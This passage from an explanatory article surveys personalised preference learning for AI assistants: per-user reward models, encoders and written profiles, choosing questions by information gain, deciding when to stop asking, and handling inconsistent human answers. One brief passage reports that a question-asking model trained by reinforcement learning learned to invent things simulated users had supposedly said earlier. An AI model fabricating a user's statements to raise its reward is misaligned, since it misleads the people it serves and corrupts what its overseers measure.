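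One test of PAL used a dataset of summaries in which one group of users always preferred the longer summary and a smaller group always preferred the shorter one. With ten answers from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, almost as many as for the users it was trained on (92.8%). Ten answers reveal a lot about a user's preferences when users differ in only one respect and follow a fixed rule.

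### A hidden variable

Both methods above fit new weights for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network, the encoder, to estimate a hidden variable z from a few of a person's comparisons. This variable is a list of numbers that represents that person. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so the utility gap in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes r(A, z) − r(B, z).

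The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in z, so it also expresses how uncertain it is. Poddar and colleagues train both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the person's choices − β × KL(encoder's estimate of z, prior for z)

The second term penalises KL divergence from a prior shared by all users, so the encoder learns to depart from that prior only when doing so makes a person's choices easier to predict. A new user answers two to eight questions, and the model needs no further training.

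In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that methods that use an encoder took under a millisecond to estimate a new user's preferences, while methods that fit weights took roughly a tenth of a second. But in a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users, the hidden-variable method stopped improving early. Judges preferred its responses to unpersonalised ones 78% of the time after five answers from the user, and 80% after both ten and twenty. Reward factorisation rose from 77% after five answers to 83% after ten and 85% after twenty.

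Worse, the reward model can learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in a dataset with four constructed types of user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. With two language models and three values of β, the encoder produced practically the same z for every user. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a pooled model.

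Kim and Kim give two reasons. First, comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress into a few numbers, so z is unreliable early in training. Second, the text of the two answers already explains many choices, so the reward model can do fairly well without z, and the KL penalty then falls to zero. On a much simpler dataset about pets, the method predicted almost every choice correctly with the smaller language model but only 75% of them with the larger one.

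The failure is easy to miss because the system still produces a z for each user and predicts better than chance. Kim and Kim test for it by reversing every choice a person made and running the encoder again. The mean of z should change sign while the variance stays the same, but if the encoder has collapsed, neither changes. They then trained the encoder to respond correctly to reversed choices, which raised accuracy to about 62% and kept z informative in every setting they tried. Anyone building such a system for Ana can run the same check on her answers in a few seconds.

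### Storing the uncertainty

Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with shared features. The encoder turns each of a person's comparisons into a rough estimate of that person's position, with a variance, and the system averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The combined variance is

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

Combining three comparisons, each with a variance of 1, gives an estimate with a variance of 1/3. The person's weights on the features then depend on how close this estimate is to each of several shared taste profiles, which also have variances.

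When a person's weights are spread over features that disagree about two answers, the system becomes less confident about which one the person will choose:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ/√(1 + πv/8)))

Here μ is the average utility gap across the features, and v measures how much the features disagree. When μ is 2, the probability is 88% if the features all agree (v = 0), but only 78% if v is 4. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's chatbot ratings, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual choices was 2.7 percentage points with this method, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model.

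A weakness of the formula for σ² is that it depends on how many comparisons there are and how clear each one looks, but not on whether they agree. If Ana picks short, short and long, the combined variance can be as low as if she had picked short three times.

### A starting point trained to adapt

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also give each user weights on shared features, but they train the starting weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, begins with the same weights w₀ for everyone and takes one small step in the direction that makes the new user's answers more probable:

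w = w₀ − α × (gradient of the prediction error on the user's answers)

Suppose the starting weight on shortness is −0.5, because most users like long answers. The system then predicts a 38% chance that Ana will pick a short answer. If she picks one, the gradient is −0.62, so her weight rises to 0.12 with α = 1, but only to −0.44 with α = 0.1. The starting weight works like the 30% in the first calculation, and α sets how much one answer changes it.

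To train w₀, Cai and colleagues split each past user's answers into two parts. They take the step using one part, measure the error on the other, and adjust both w₀ and the features to reduce that error. This favors a starting point that predicts well after the step, whereas an ordinary average of past users' weights only has to predict well before it. They also give more weight to users whose answers remain hard to predict.

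On PRISM, this method predicted 64.9% of choices, compared with 64.4% for a pooled model that ignores who the user is. When Cai and colleagues trained each person's weights separately, without the learned starting point w₀, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model. The settings for PRISM let each person's weights move only slightly from w₀, so some of the gain may come from better shared features and not from anything the system learned about individuals.

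### Learned tokens and written profiles

The methods so far estimate a reward, which then has to guide a language model's answers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) presents P-DPO, which trains the language model itself. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities as the score:

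u(A) = β × ln(probability of A under the trained model / probability of A under the starting model)

P-DPO trains a model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones, and it adds a vector for each user. This vector is a few learned tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model processes before the request as if they were words. One part of the vector is tied to the user's identifier, and another comes from any text about the user. Training uses each comparison twice, once with that user's own tokens and once with the tokens of a generic "user 0". The generic tokens therefore come to represent what people generally prefer, and a new user can start with them.

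On the summaries dataset, Chen and colleagues report that P-DPO predicted 91% of the choices of people it was trained on but only 55% of new users' choices. Comparing this with PAL's result is unfair because PAL had ten answers from each new user. Still, the 55% figure shows how little the generic tokens help someone who differs from the average. Ana would get only these generic predictions until the system trained on her answers.

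A written profile avoids this training. A language model reads Ana's choices, writes a few sentences such as "likes full answers, wants the reservations spelled out", and reads them again before each answer:

profile = summary(choices), answer = model(request, profile)

*POPI* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the summary, so that it keeps the details that lead to answers the person prefers. Ana can read and correct such a profile and take it to a different assistant, which she couldn't do with six unnamed weights. A sentence can also include a reason or an exception. But unless the summary includes the figure, "Prefers short answers" reads the same whether the evidence supports it at 54% or at 99%.

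People's own descriptions of what they want make weaker profiles. Shenfeld and colleagues compared unpersonalised responses with responses that followed instructions PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. The responses that followed instructions won 62% of the time, while those personalised by reward factorisation, using five answers from the user, won 77%. However, the judges were language models playing the participants, and the features had been trained on similar simulated judgments. Cai and colleagues used real people's choices in their tests, and found that profiles a language model wrote from earlier choices scored 64.4%, the same as a pooled model.

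| Method | What the system stores for Ana | Answers it needs | How it handles a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | About six weights | 10–20 | Fits her weights and leaves the features alone |
| PAL | One weight per prototype | 10–20 in the summaries test | Starts from the average user, then fits her weights |
| Hidden variable | A mean and a variance for each number in z | 2–8 | The encoder reads her answers |
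| Meta Reward Modeling | Two weights | About three conversations on PRISM | Takes one step from the trained starting point |
| P-DPO | A few learned tokens | Enough for a training run | Uses generic tokens until then |
| Written profile | A few sentences | None if she writes it herself | She writes it, or a model drafts it from her first choices |

### Large gains for invented users, small ones for real people

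These methods do best on simulated users. On real people's choices, they usually beat a pooled model by only one or two percentage points. On the PRISM dataset, Lee and colleagues report 61.8% accuracy for their method and 60.1% for a pooled model. Several older methods did no better than the pooled model on that dataset, and some did worse.

Real people may give too few answers, or the datasets may contain little disagreement to learn from. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often give raters strict instructions and check that the raters follow them, which makes them answer alike. We can't tell from the published accuracies which explanation is right.

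Personalisation can also make predictions worse for new users. On a synthetic dataset with very diverse users, Lee and colleagues found that reward factorisation predicted 94.4% of choices for users it was trained on, but only 81.1% for new ones. A pooled model predicted 90.5% for the same new users. A system should therefore test its personal estimate against the pooled one on answers from Ana that it has set aside, and use the personal one only if it predicts them better.

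A method's average accuracy can hide users for whom it fails. Cai and colleagues report that on PRISM, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was only 38%, which is worse than guessing at random. They take this as a sign that some users' preferences are hard to learn, but chance alone could produce a similar result. If the system had a 65% chance of being right on each comparison for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. Researchers would need to test the same people again to find out which users the method consistently serves badly.

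### Which past users a system needs

Suppose all past users who like long answers also like caveats, and those who dislike one dislike the other. Their weights on the two features might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). From their choices, the system can learn how much each user likes or dislikes the two features together, but not how to separate a preference for length from a preference for caveats. If Ana wants caveats and doesn't care about length, the system can't reliably represent her preferences. Data from a single past user who likes length but dislikes caveats, with weights (1, −1), would let the system begin to separate the two.

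Kang (2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. In each round of the model, a user chooses among some answers, and the system updates its estimates of both the shared features and all the users' weights. Regret is the utility a user loses when the system's top answer isn't that user's best one.

Kang's condition is that users' weights cover every direction in which an error in the features could change somebody's best answer. If it holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if the system simply acts on its current estimates and never experiments on purpose. If it fails, total regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learner in a broad class. A simple way to satisfy the condition is for the matrix

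G = average over users of w × wᵀ

to have full rank, which means that no combination of features goes unweighted by everyone. The weights (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1) fail this check, and adding (1, −1) passes it. The diversity that counts is in people's weights, so a thousand users from fifty countries could fail the check if they all traded length against caveats in the same way.

The theorem is of limited direct use for Ana because it covers a fixed group of returning users, and she is new. It also puts no limit on how long learning takes. In Kang's simulation, ten users made about 40,000 choices each, and one of the three runs still produced a wrong recommendation after 379,000 of its 400,000 rounds.

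The "necessary" half also looks weaker than the "sufficient" one. Kang assumes that each user's best answer beats all others by some minimum margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. Under those assumptions, it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail for a fixed group. If none of these users' choices can reveal an error in the features, that error leaves all their scores unchanged, so it can't change their best answers either. Kang's own result for learning from stored data reaches its fast rate under these assumptions without the diversity condition.

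The intuition still holds for newcomers, because an error that has been harmless to everyone so far can matter to the next person. Kang compares the condition to one in research on transfer learning, where the training tasks have to cover whatever a later task will need. Developers can roughly test the condition by checking whether past users' weights vary along every feature. If they don't, developers can recruit people with unusual combinations of tastes.

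### Do shared features bring back a shared objective?

Two people with opposite weights get opposite rankings even when they share the same features. The features are closer to a vocabulary than to an objective, so they can express both a preference for long responses and a preference for short ones.

The majority no longer decides what Ana gets, but other users' past choices still strongly influence which features she can weight. Training selects the features that together best explain all the past choices, so a feature that matters to one user in a thousand barely improves the fit. If the system has room for six features, that one won't be among them. Ana can't add it herself, because she can only choose weights for the features the system already has.

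Suppose a user avoids restaurants with television screens, but the system has no feature for screens. Her choices will look partly random, and the system may conclude that she has weak preferences when she has a strong one. It may also attribute her choices to another feature. If restaurants with screens are usually cheap, the system will infer that she likes expensive restaurants, and could then recommend an expensive one that has a screen.

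Ana can also care about a feature that the system includes but want a value outside the range it allows. If PAL's prototypes are at two and ten sentences and she wants twenty, the closest any mixture can get is ten. The system will then predict that she prefers twelve sentences to eighteen, when the opposite is true. More answers only increase the system's confidence that ten is the best estimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later system could add prototypes as new kinds of user arrive.

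A system can often notice when its shared features don't capture a user's preferences. If Ana answers a repeated question the same way each time, but the system still predicts her other choices poorly as it collects more answers, the features are probably at fault. The system can then ask her for a reason and write it into her profile, or learn an extra feature from her data alone. Both require more from her than ten quick choices. Shared features therefore reduce the number of answers needed by less for unusual users, and a system that stops at ten answers will serve them worst.

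### Language models that stop learning from new evidence

A developer might instead let a language model infer Ana's tastes from the conversation. The model can already represent a wide range of preferences, including a dislike of television screens, but it may not weigh the evidence correctly as more comes in.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used simulated travellers to test how well language models estimate a person's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It was then told which flight the traveller preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule got better from round to round. The language models had the same evidence but improved little, if at all, after the first round.

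The researchers then fine-tuned language models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the early ones that turned out to be wrong. The trained models improved over the rounds much as the program did. They also did better than models trained on the travellers' true favourites, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

Training a model on the program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training it on the user's true favourites. After Ana has chosen one cheap direct flight over an expensive one with a change, nobody can tell whether she cares about the price or the change. If the model is trained on her true favourite in the next round, it learns to give an answer that the evidence doesn't support. The program's recommendations instead teach it to make a sensible guess from her choices so far, and to revise that guess when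 she next pays extra to fly direct.

The models in that test are now more than a year old, and current ones may do better without special training. Builders can check this by giving an assistant a simulated user's choices one at a time and seeing whether its predictions keep improving. The Bayesian teacher could list the possible weights and calculate how well each set fitted a traveller's choices because all its travellers cared only about the same four features. But Ana could turn down a flight because it lands at an airport her father finds hard to reach, and none of those weights would explain her choice.

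## Choosing which question to ask next

Ana's assistant can choose what to ask her instead of waiting for evidence of her taste. The choice matters because the assistant would learn almost nothing from ten comparisons between nearly identical answers. In active preference learning, the system picks each question by estimating how much it would learn from the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer reduces the system's uncertainty. The unit is the bit. If two possibilities have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

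H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the system is certain.

Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to prefer short or long answers, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It could show her a mild contrast, such as four sentences against six. With a utility gap of 1, her choice matches her taste 73% of the time. That leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty, so her choice gives 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits of information. A stark contrast, such as two sentences against a full page, might have a gap of 3. Her choice would then match her taste 95.3% of the time, leaving 0.28 bits of uncertainty and giving 0.72 bits of information.

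The same numbers come from a second formula, which shows more clearly what makes a question bad:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty about her answer if the system knew her taste

| What Ana compares | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if her taste were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Four sentences or six | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
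| Two sentences or a page | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A clear answer or a garbled one | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Nearly everyone prefers the clear answer to the garbled one, so the assistant learns nothing about Ana's preferred length from her choice between them. Repeating a question also yields less information each time. Once the assistant is 73% sure, another mild contrast yields only 0.13 bits.

The stark contrast always scores highest by this measure, but it can still be the worse question. The 0.953 is the model's prediction, which is least reliable for options that no real assistant would offer. If the choice is between one word and ten pages on tipping in Lisbon, Ana may take the one word even though she likes full answers. The assistant would then put the odds at 20 to 1 that she prefers short ones, and would need three mild answers in the other direction to get back to even. Reading ten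 pages to answer one question is also tedious.

The assistant can't find a person's limit with stark questions either. Suppose Ana will pay extra to avoid changing planes, and the assistant knows her limit is between 20 and 200 euros. She could answer instantly if asked about 5 euros or 1,000, but the assistant already knows what she would say. Asking about 110 euros halves the range. As the range narrows, each question gets closer to her limit and harder for her to answer.

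### Easy questions for robots

The modern version of the method comes largely from robotics. People can't easily demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre safely, or give one a score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore had a program generate pairs of manoeuvres and ask people which they preferred. The program chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of reward functions as possible, which is called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

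*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed a flaw in volume removal. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal favours splitting the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. The paper proved that two identical options get the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on a different one. In the table, volume removal would rate the first three questions equally, because the system gives each answer a 50% chance.

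Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

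### The procedure as a loop

1. Write down the current belief. The assistant gives even odds that Ana prefers short or long answers.
2. List candidate questions, such as several pairs of answers about visas.
3. Score each one by its expected information gain, minus a cost for her time.
4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the belief with Bayes' rule.
6. Stop if no remaining question is worth asking. Otherwise go back to step 2.

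The loop chooses each question without accounting for later ones. Bıyık and colleagues apply a result showing that it can still gather 90% of the information that the best possible sequence would, with at most 2.3 times as many questions. This guarantee assumes a fixed list of questions and a correct choice model.

For a chatbot, the belief can be about how much weight the user gives to each feature in a set shared across users. Shenfeld and colleagues find the combination of features that a new user's choices have revealed least about, then generate two responses that differ in that combination for the user to compare. In tests with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

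The candidates can also be questions in words. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list possible solutions, discard those that contradict what the user has said, propose questions, and estimate the answer to each question under each remaining solution. The paper illustrates the scoring with a game of 20 Questions in which the model has to identify a celebrity. Asking whether the celebrity is European gains 0.80 bits of information, while asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01, because the answer would be uncertain even if the model knew who the celebrity was.

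With this loop, GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities, compared with 45 when the researchers only told it to ask informative questions. It identified 50 when it saw the same kind of candidates but picked the question by its own judgement, and 52 when it kept possibilities that contradicted earlier answers. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may need less help. Tastes are harder to identify than celebrities because there is no fixed list of possibilities. In a test on film recommendations for 200 simulated users, the full method still helped, but choosing questions only by how uncertain the answer was did no better than plain prompting.

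Some facts about a person don help an assistant with the choices it has to make. For example, learning Ana's taste in hotel pools is of little use if her assistant never books a hotel that has one. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a question by how much its answer should help predict the other answers the system will need. The method was tested on British and American responses to the World Values Survey, with 131 questions to choose from. Asking one question gave 43.5% of the improvement in accuracy that having all of a person's answers would give, and asking two gave 70.1%.

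### Letting the model write open questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, skipped the calculation and prompted GPT-4 to interview people. They call this generative elicitation. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented test cases for the person to judge. The 388 participants each had five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the transcript.

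Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. Yes-or-no questions worked better than these paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference on moral questions could have been due to chance. The interviews did better in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure, and people found them no more demanding than writing. For articles, open questions also did significantly better than having people label examples.

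An interview can raise cases that a person would not have thought of. Ana might write "I eat fish but no meat" and never mention stock, but a model could ask about a vegetable soup made with chicken stock. The experiment tested only whether GPT-4's questions beat a few simple alternatives, not whether they were the best available.

### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a full user profile, remove its answers one at a time, and train a model to ask the questions that would recover them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes another method, which simulates whole conversations and rewards questions that lead to a correct final answer.

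A model rewarded only for the final result can do worse by asking questions than it would by asking none. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with a small statistical model that had learned which preferences go together. Each could ask a simulated user five of 15 possible questions about how to answer a problem in medicine, mathematics, common sense or social reasoning. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with the user's full profile, the statistical model averaged 80.8 and the trained model 68.5. Asking nothing and using the average user's preferences scored about 75.5.

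The trained model asked everyone much the same questions. On the mathematics problems, its next question never depended on the user's answer. It was rewarded only at the end, so training couldn't show which question had helped. The model was also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. When the simulated users were more talkative, it learned to make up things they had said earlier, and they responded as if they had said them.

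Most of the statistical model's advantage came from using information about which preferences go together. Choosing the questions carefully helped less, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found a much larger reduction in the number of questions needed, perhaps because their system could write new pairs of answers as needed, while this one had to pick from a short list.

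*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that relies on prompting instead of training. A language model reads some typical requests, lists the ways the possible responses differ, and asks about the differences the user hasn't settled yet. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

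| Test | CLIPR | Generative elicitation | Learning from the user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests, simulated users | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Tidying a house, simulated users | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Fetching objects, simulated users | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Familiar kitchen requests, 30 people | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New kinds of request, 30 people | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

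The figures measure how often each system chose the preferred action. CLIPR's lead over generative elicitation on new kinds of request was too small to rule out chance. Its advantage elsewhere may come from turning the answers into rules and learning from feedback on its decisions, rather than from asking better questions. The study with people used a fixed set of preferences, so it tested whether the systems could recover known tastes, whereas Ana may be less sure of hers.

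### Tired, steered and improvised answers

Every question takes time, and people answer less carefully as a long questionnaire goes on. *Value of Information* (2026) adds that frequent questions can frustrate people and erode their trust, and that some questions ask for sensitive information. Because a person may not reply at all, *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights information gain by the probability of an answer. If Ana replies to the full-page comparison only one time in five, its expected gain falls from 0.72 bits to 0.14, which is less than the mild contrast offers if she always answers it.

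The wording of a question can also create a preference. In one of CLIPR's sample conversations, the system asks about snacks: "healthier options like fruit, or indulgent ones like cookies?" The labels suggest that one answer is more respectable. Ana might answer "healthier" to this question, but "crisps" if the assistant asked what she would like at nine in the evening. Li and colleagues looked for this effect and found that people interviewed by the model judged the test cases much as others did. But the comparison was between groups, so individual shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

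People also make up answers on the spot. One of their participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Ana has never taken a night train, but if the assistant asks whether she prefers the upper or lower berth, she will probably name one. An "about equal" option lets her answer without inventing a preference. With the setting that Bıyık and colleagues used in simulations, a person chooses it 46% of the time when the alternatives are equally good and 10% of the time when their utilities differ by 3.

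The assistant can detect improvised answers by repeating a question after a few days, once Ana has probably forgotten her first answer. It should repeat a question with a stark contrast, because a single repeat of a mild one provides almost no evidence. Someone with a stable taste gives the same answer twice 91% of the time when the gap is 3, but only 61% of the time when the gap is 1. Someone answering at random does so 50% of the time.

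If a question's wording planted a preference, repeating the same words may plant it again, so the assistant should change the wording and swap the order of the options. If Ana picks whichever hotel comes first both times, she is responding to the order. *Utility Engineering* (2025) varies both wording and order when it measures the preferences of language models, and records how often each option wins instead of relying on one answer. Developers can also test the effect of wording by giving different versions to different users. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this, with "Which path do you prefer?" as the neutral version.

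### When to stop asking

A system can stop asking when further questions would reveal little. Xu and colleagues stop when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best first question's score. On the World Values Survey, their system stopped after about 8 questions, having achieved 93.5% of the possible improvement. On a second survey, with 33 questions to choose from, it also stopped after about 8 but had achieved only 62.5%. Bıyık and colleagues stop when the best question's information gain doesn't justify the time it takes to answer, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of Ana's time a bit of information is worth.

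For an assistant, it makes more sense to ask whether any likely answer would change what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the corresponding formula, which in simplified form is:

value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

One mild comparison raises the assistant's chance of getting the length right from 50% to 73%. If a wrong length wastes five seconds, the comparison saves Ana an average of about 1.2 seconds on each later answer. If the comparison takes her 20 seconds, she recovers that time after about 17 answers, less than a day's use.

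Now suppose the assistant is already 90% sure that she prefers long answers. A mild comparison would still gain 0.06 bits, but it isn't worth asking for, because even a surprising reply would leave the assistant 77% sure and it would keep writing long answers. A stark comparison might be worth asking for, since there is a 14% chance of a reply that would make short answers the better choice.

The assistant can stop too soon if it only considers whether the next answer could change its choice. If it is 80% sure, one surprising answer to a mild comparison lowers that to 60%, which doesn't change its choice, but two lower it to 35%, which can. Before stopping, the assistant should check whether two or three answers together could change its choice, and whether that is likely enough to justify asking more questions. It should also stop whenever Ana says she has had enough.

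The assistant can start asking questions again if its decisions turn out worse than expected. CLIPR considers asking a new question when its accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. It then tests any revised rules on the decisions it has made since the last revision, and keeps them only if they do at least as well as the old ones.

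## Handling answers that contradict each other

Ana's assistant has found three flights to Athens. It shows them to her two at a time, and each time she picks the flight that is better on more of three attributes.

| Flight | Price | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheapest | Slowest | Middling |
| B | Middling | Fastest | Least comfortable |
| C | Dearest | Middling | Most comfortable |

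A beats B on price and comfort, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and comfort. Ana therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The mathematician Kenneth May described such cycles in 1954.

No utility function fits these answers, because they are circular. The cycle could also cost Ana money through what economists call a money pump. If she had a ticket for B, she would pay five euros to swap it for A, five more to swap A for C, and five more to swap C for B. She would then have the ticket she started with and 15 euros less.

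A model that assumes noisy rationality removes the contradiction by treating Ana as indifferent. The three utility gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, so making one of her answers more probable makes at least one of the others less probable. The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when all three utilities are equal, which gives her answers a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. If she gives the same answers ten times, the fit doesn't change. But an indifferent person would have only about a one in a thousand chance of picking A over B all ten times.

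The assistant's choice of questions can also produce a ranking that Ana's answers don't support. If it asks about A and B twice as often as about the other pairs, and her answers stay the same, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last, even though she has never picked C over B.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A single cycle is weak evidence that a person has no consistent ranking. Suppose Ana has a consistent ranking of three flights, with a utility gap of 1 between neighbouring flights. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random slips would produce a cycle about 13% of the time. If the assistant then repeated all three questions, the same cycle would have only a 6% chance of recurring.

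| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat the question after a few days | Her answers vary and the cycle rarely returns |
| Bias | Reword the question or present the facts differently | Her answer shifts predictably, and she regards one version as a mistake |
| Preference made up when asked | Ask in another way, such as for a price instead of a choice | Her answer depends on the method, and she can't say which one is right |
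| Incomplete preference | Offer "neither is better" | She picks it, and a small discount on one flight doesn't settle the matter |

Rewording a question can show that the answer depends on the wording, but not which answer to trust. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Having just been given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't make either price the correct one. The assistant learns more if it shows Ana both her answers and asks whether one was a mistake.

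A person may give contradictory answers because she had no preference until the assistant asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic is associated with the view that people construct preferences on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. Such a preference can still become stable once she has made more choices of the same kind.

If Ana's preference is incomplete, she has thought about the flights and still ranks neither above the other. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) mentions two ways to detect this. Researchers can let people say that two options are incomparable, or test whether people will pay a little to postpone the decision. If Ana would pay five euros to hold a seat on each flight until tomorrow, she may not have a ranking yet, though she may also be waiting to hear about her meeting. If a small discount on one flight doesn't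 settle the choice, she isn't merely indifferent.

### How often people reverse themselves

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order.

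On average, people gave the less common of their two answers about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Tossing a coin would give about 34–38%, rather than 50%, because the measure always counts the less common answer. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. People who considered more features also changed their answers more often. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with fewer than 50 participants, found similar instability when it repeated kidney choices on ten occasions.

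These reversals limit how well any system can predict a person. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied a lot than for people who were steady in both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random slip. Some of the steadier people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, but the researchers could not tell which from their choices alone.

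The best-known preference reversals involve bets. Many people choose a bet with a likely, moderate prize over one with an unlikely, large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Researchers often take this as evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern when people make errors in their answers. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet. If people make few errors when choosing, 80% may choose it, and if they make more errors when naming prices, only 60% may price it higher. The 20-point difference comes from the different error rates, while everyone's preference stays the same.

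O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of percentages are possible if preferences are stable, then checked 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments fell detectably outside the possible range. But a second dataset, with choices and valuations from the same people, allowed a more sensitive test, which rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the other half, so an assistant can't apply one standard correction. The rejections could also mean that the test's assumptions are wrong, such as that tastes and errors are normally distributed.

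Cailloux and Destercke describe a larger difference. One group chose between a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year and a partial clean-up for $250,000 a year, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. A second group saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two options equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases. Both shares are below half, so by the reasoning of O'Donoghue and colleagues, even this difference could in principle come from people who all preferred the partial clean-up but made many more errors when choosing than when filling in a figure.

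A user's consistency in one area may not predict their consistency in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 shoppers with 22 investment decisions that the same people made in an experiment. They scored how closely each set of choices fit some utility function. One score is the largest share of a person's choices that a single utility function can fit, which is two out of three for Ana's cycle. The shoppers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. So even if Ana is very consistent about food, the assistant should check her answers about flights separately.

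### Giving suspect answers less weight

If the assistant suspects a bias, it can discount the answer. Models of noisy rationality usually have one number, β, for how reliably people choose the better option, and apply it to every answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each one:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

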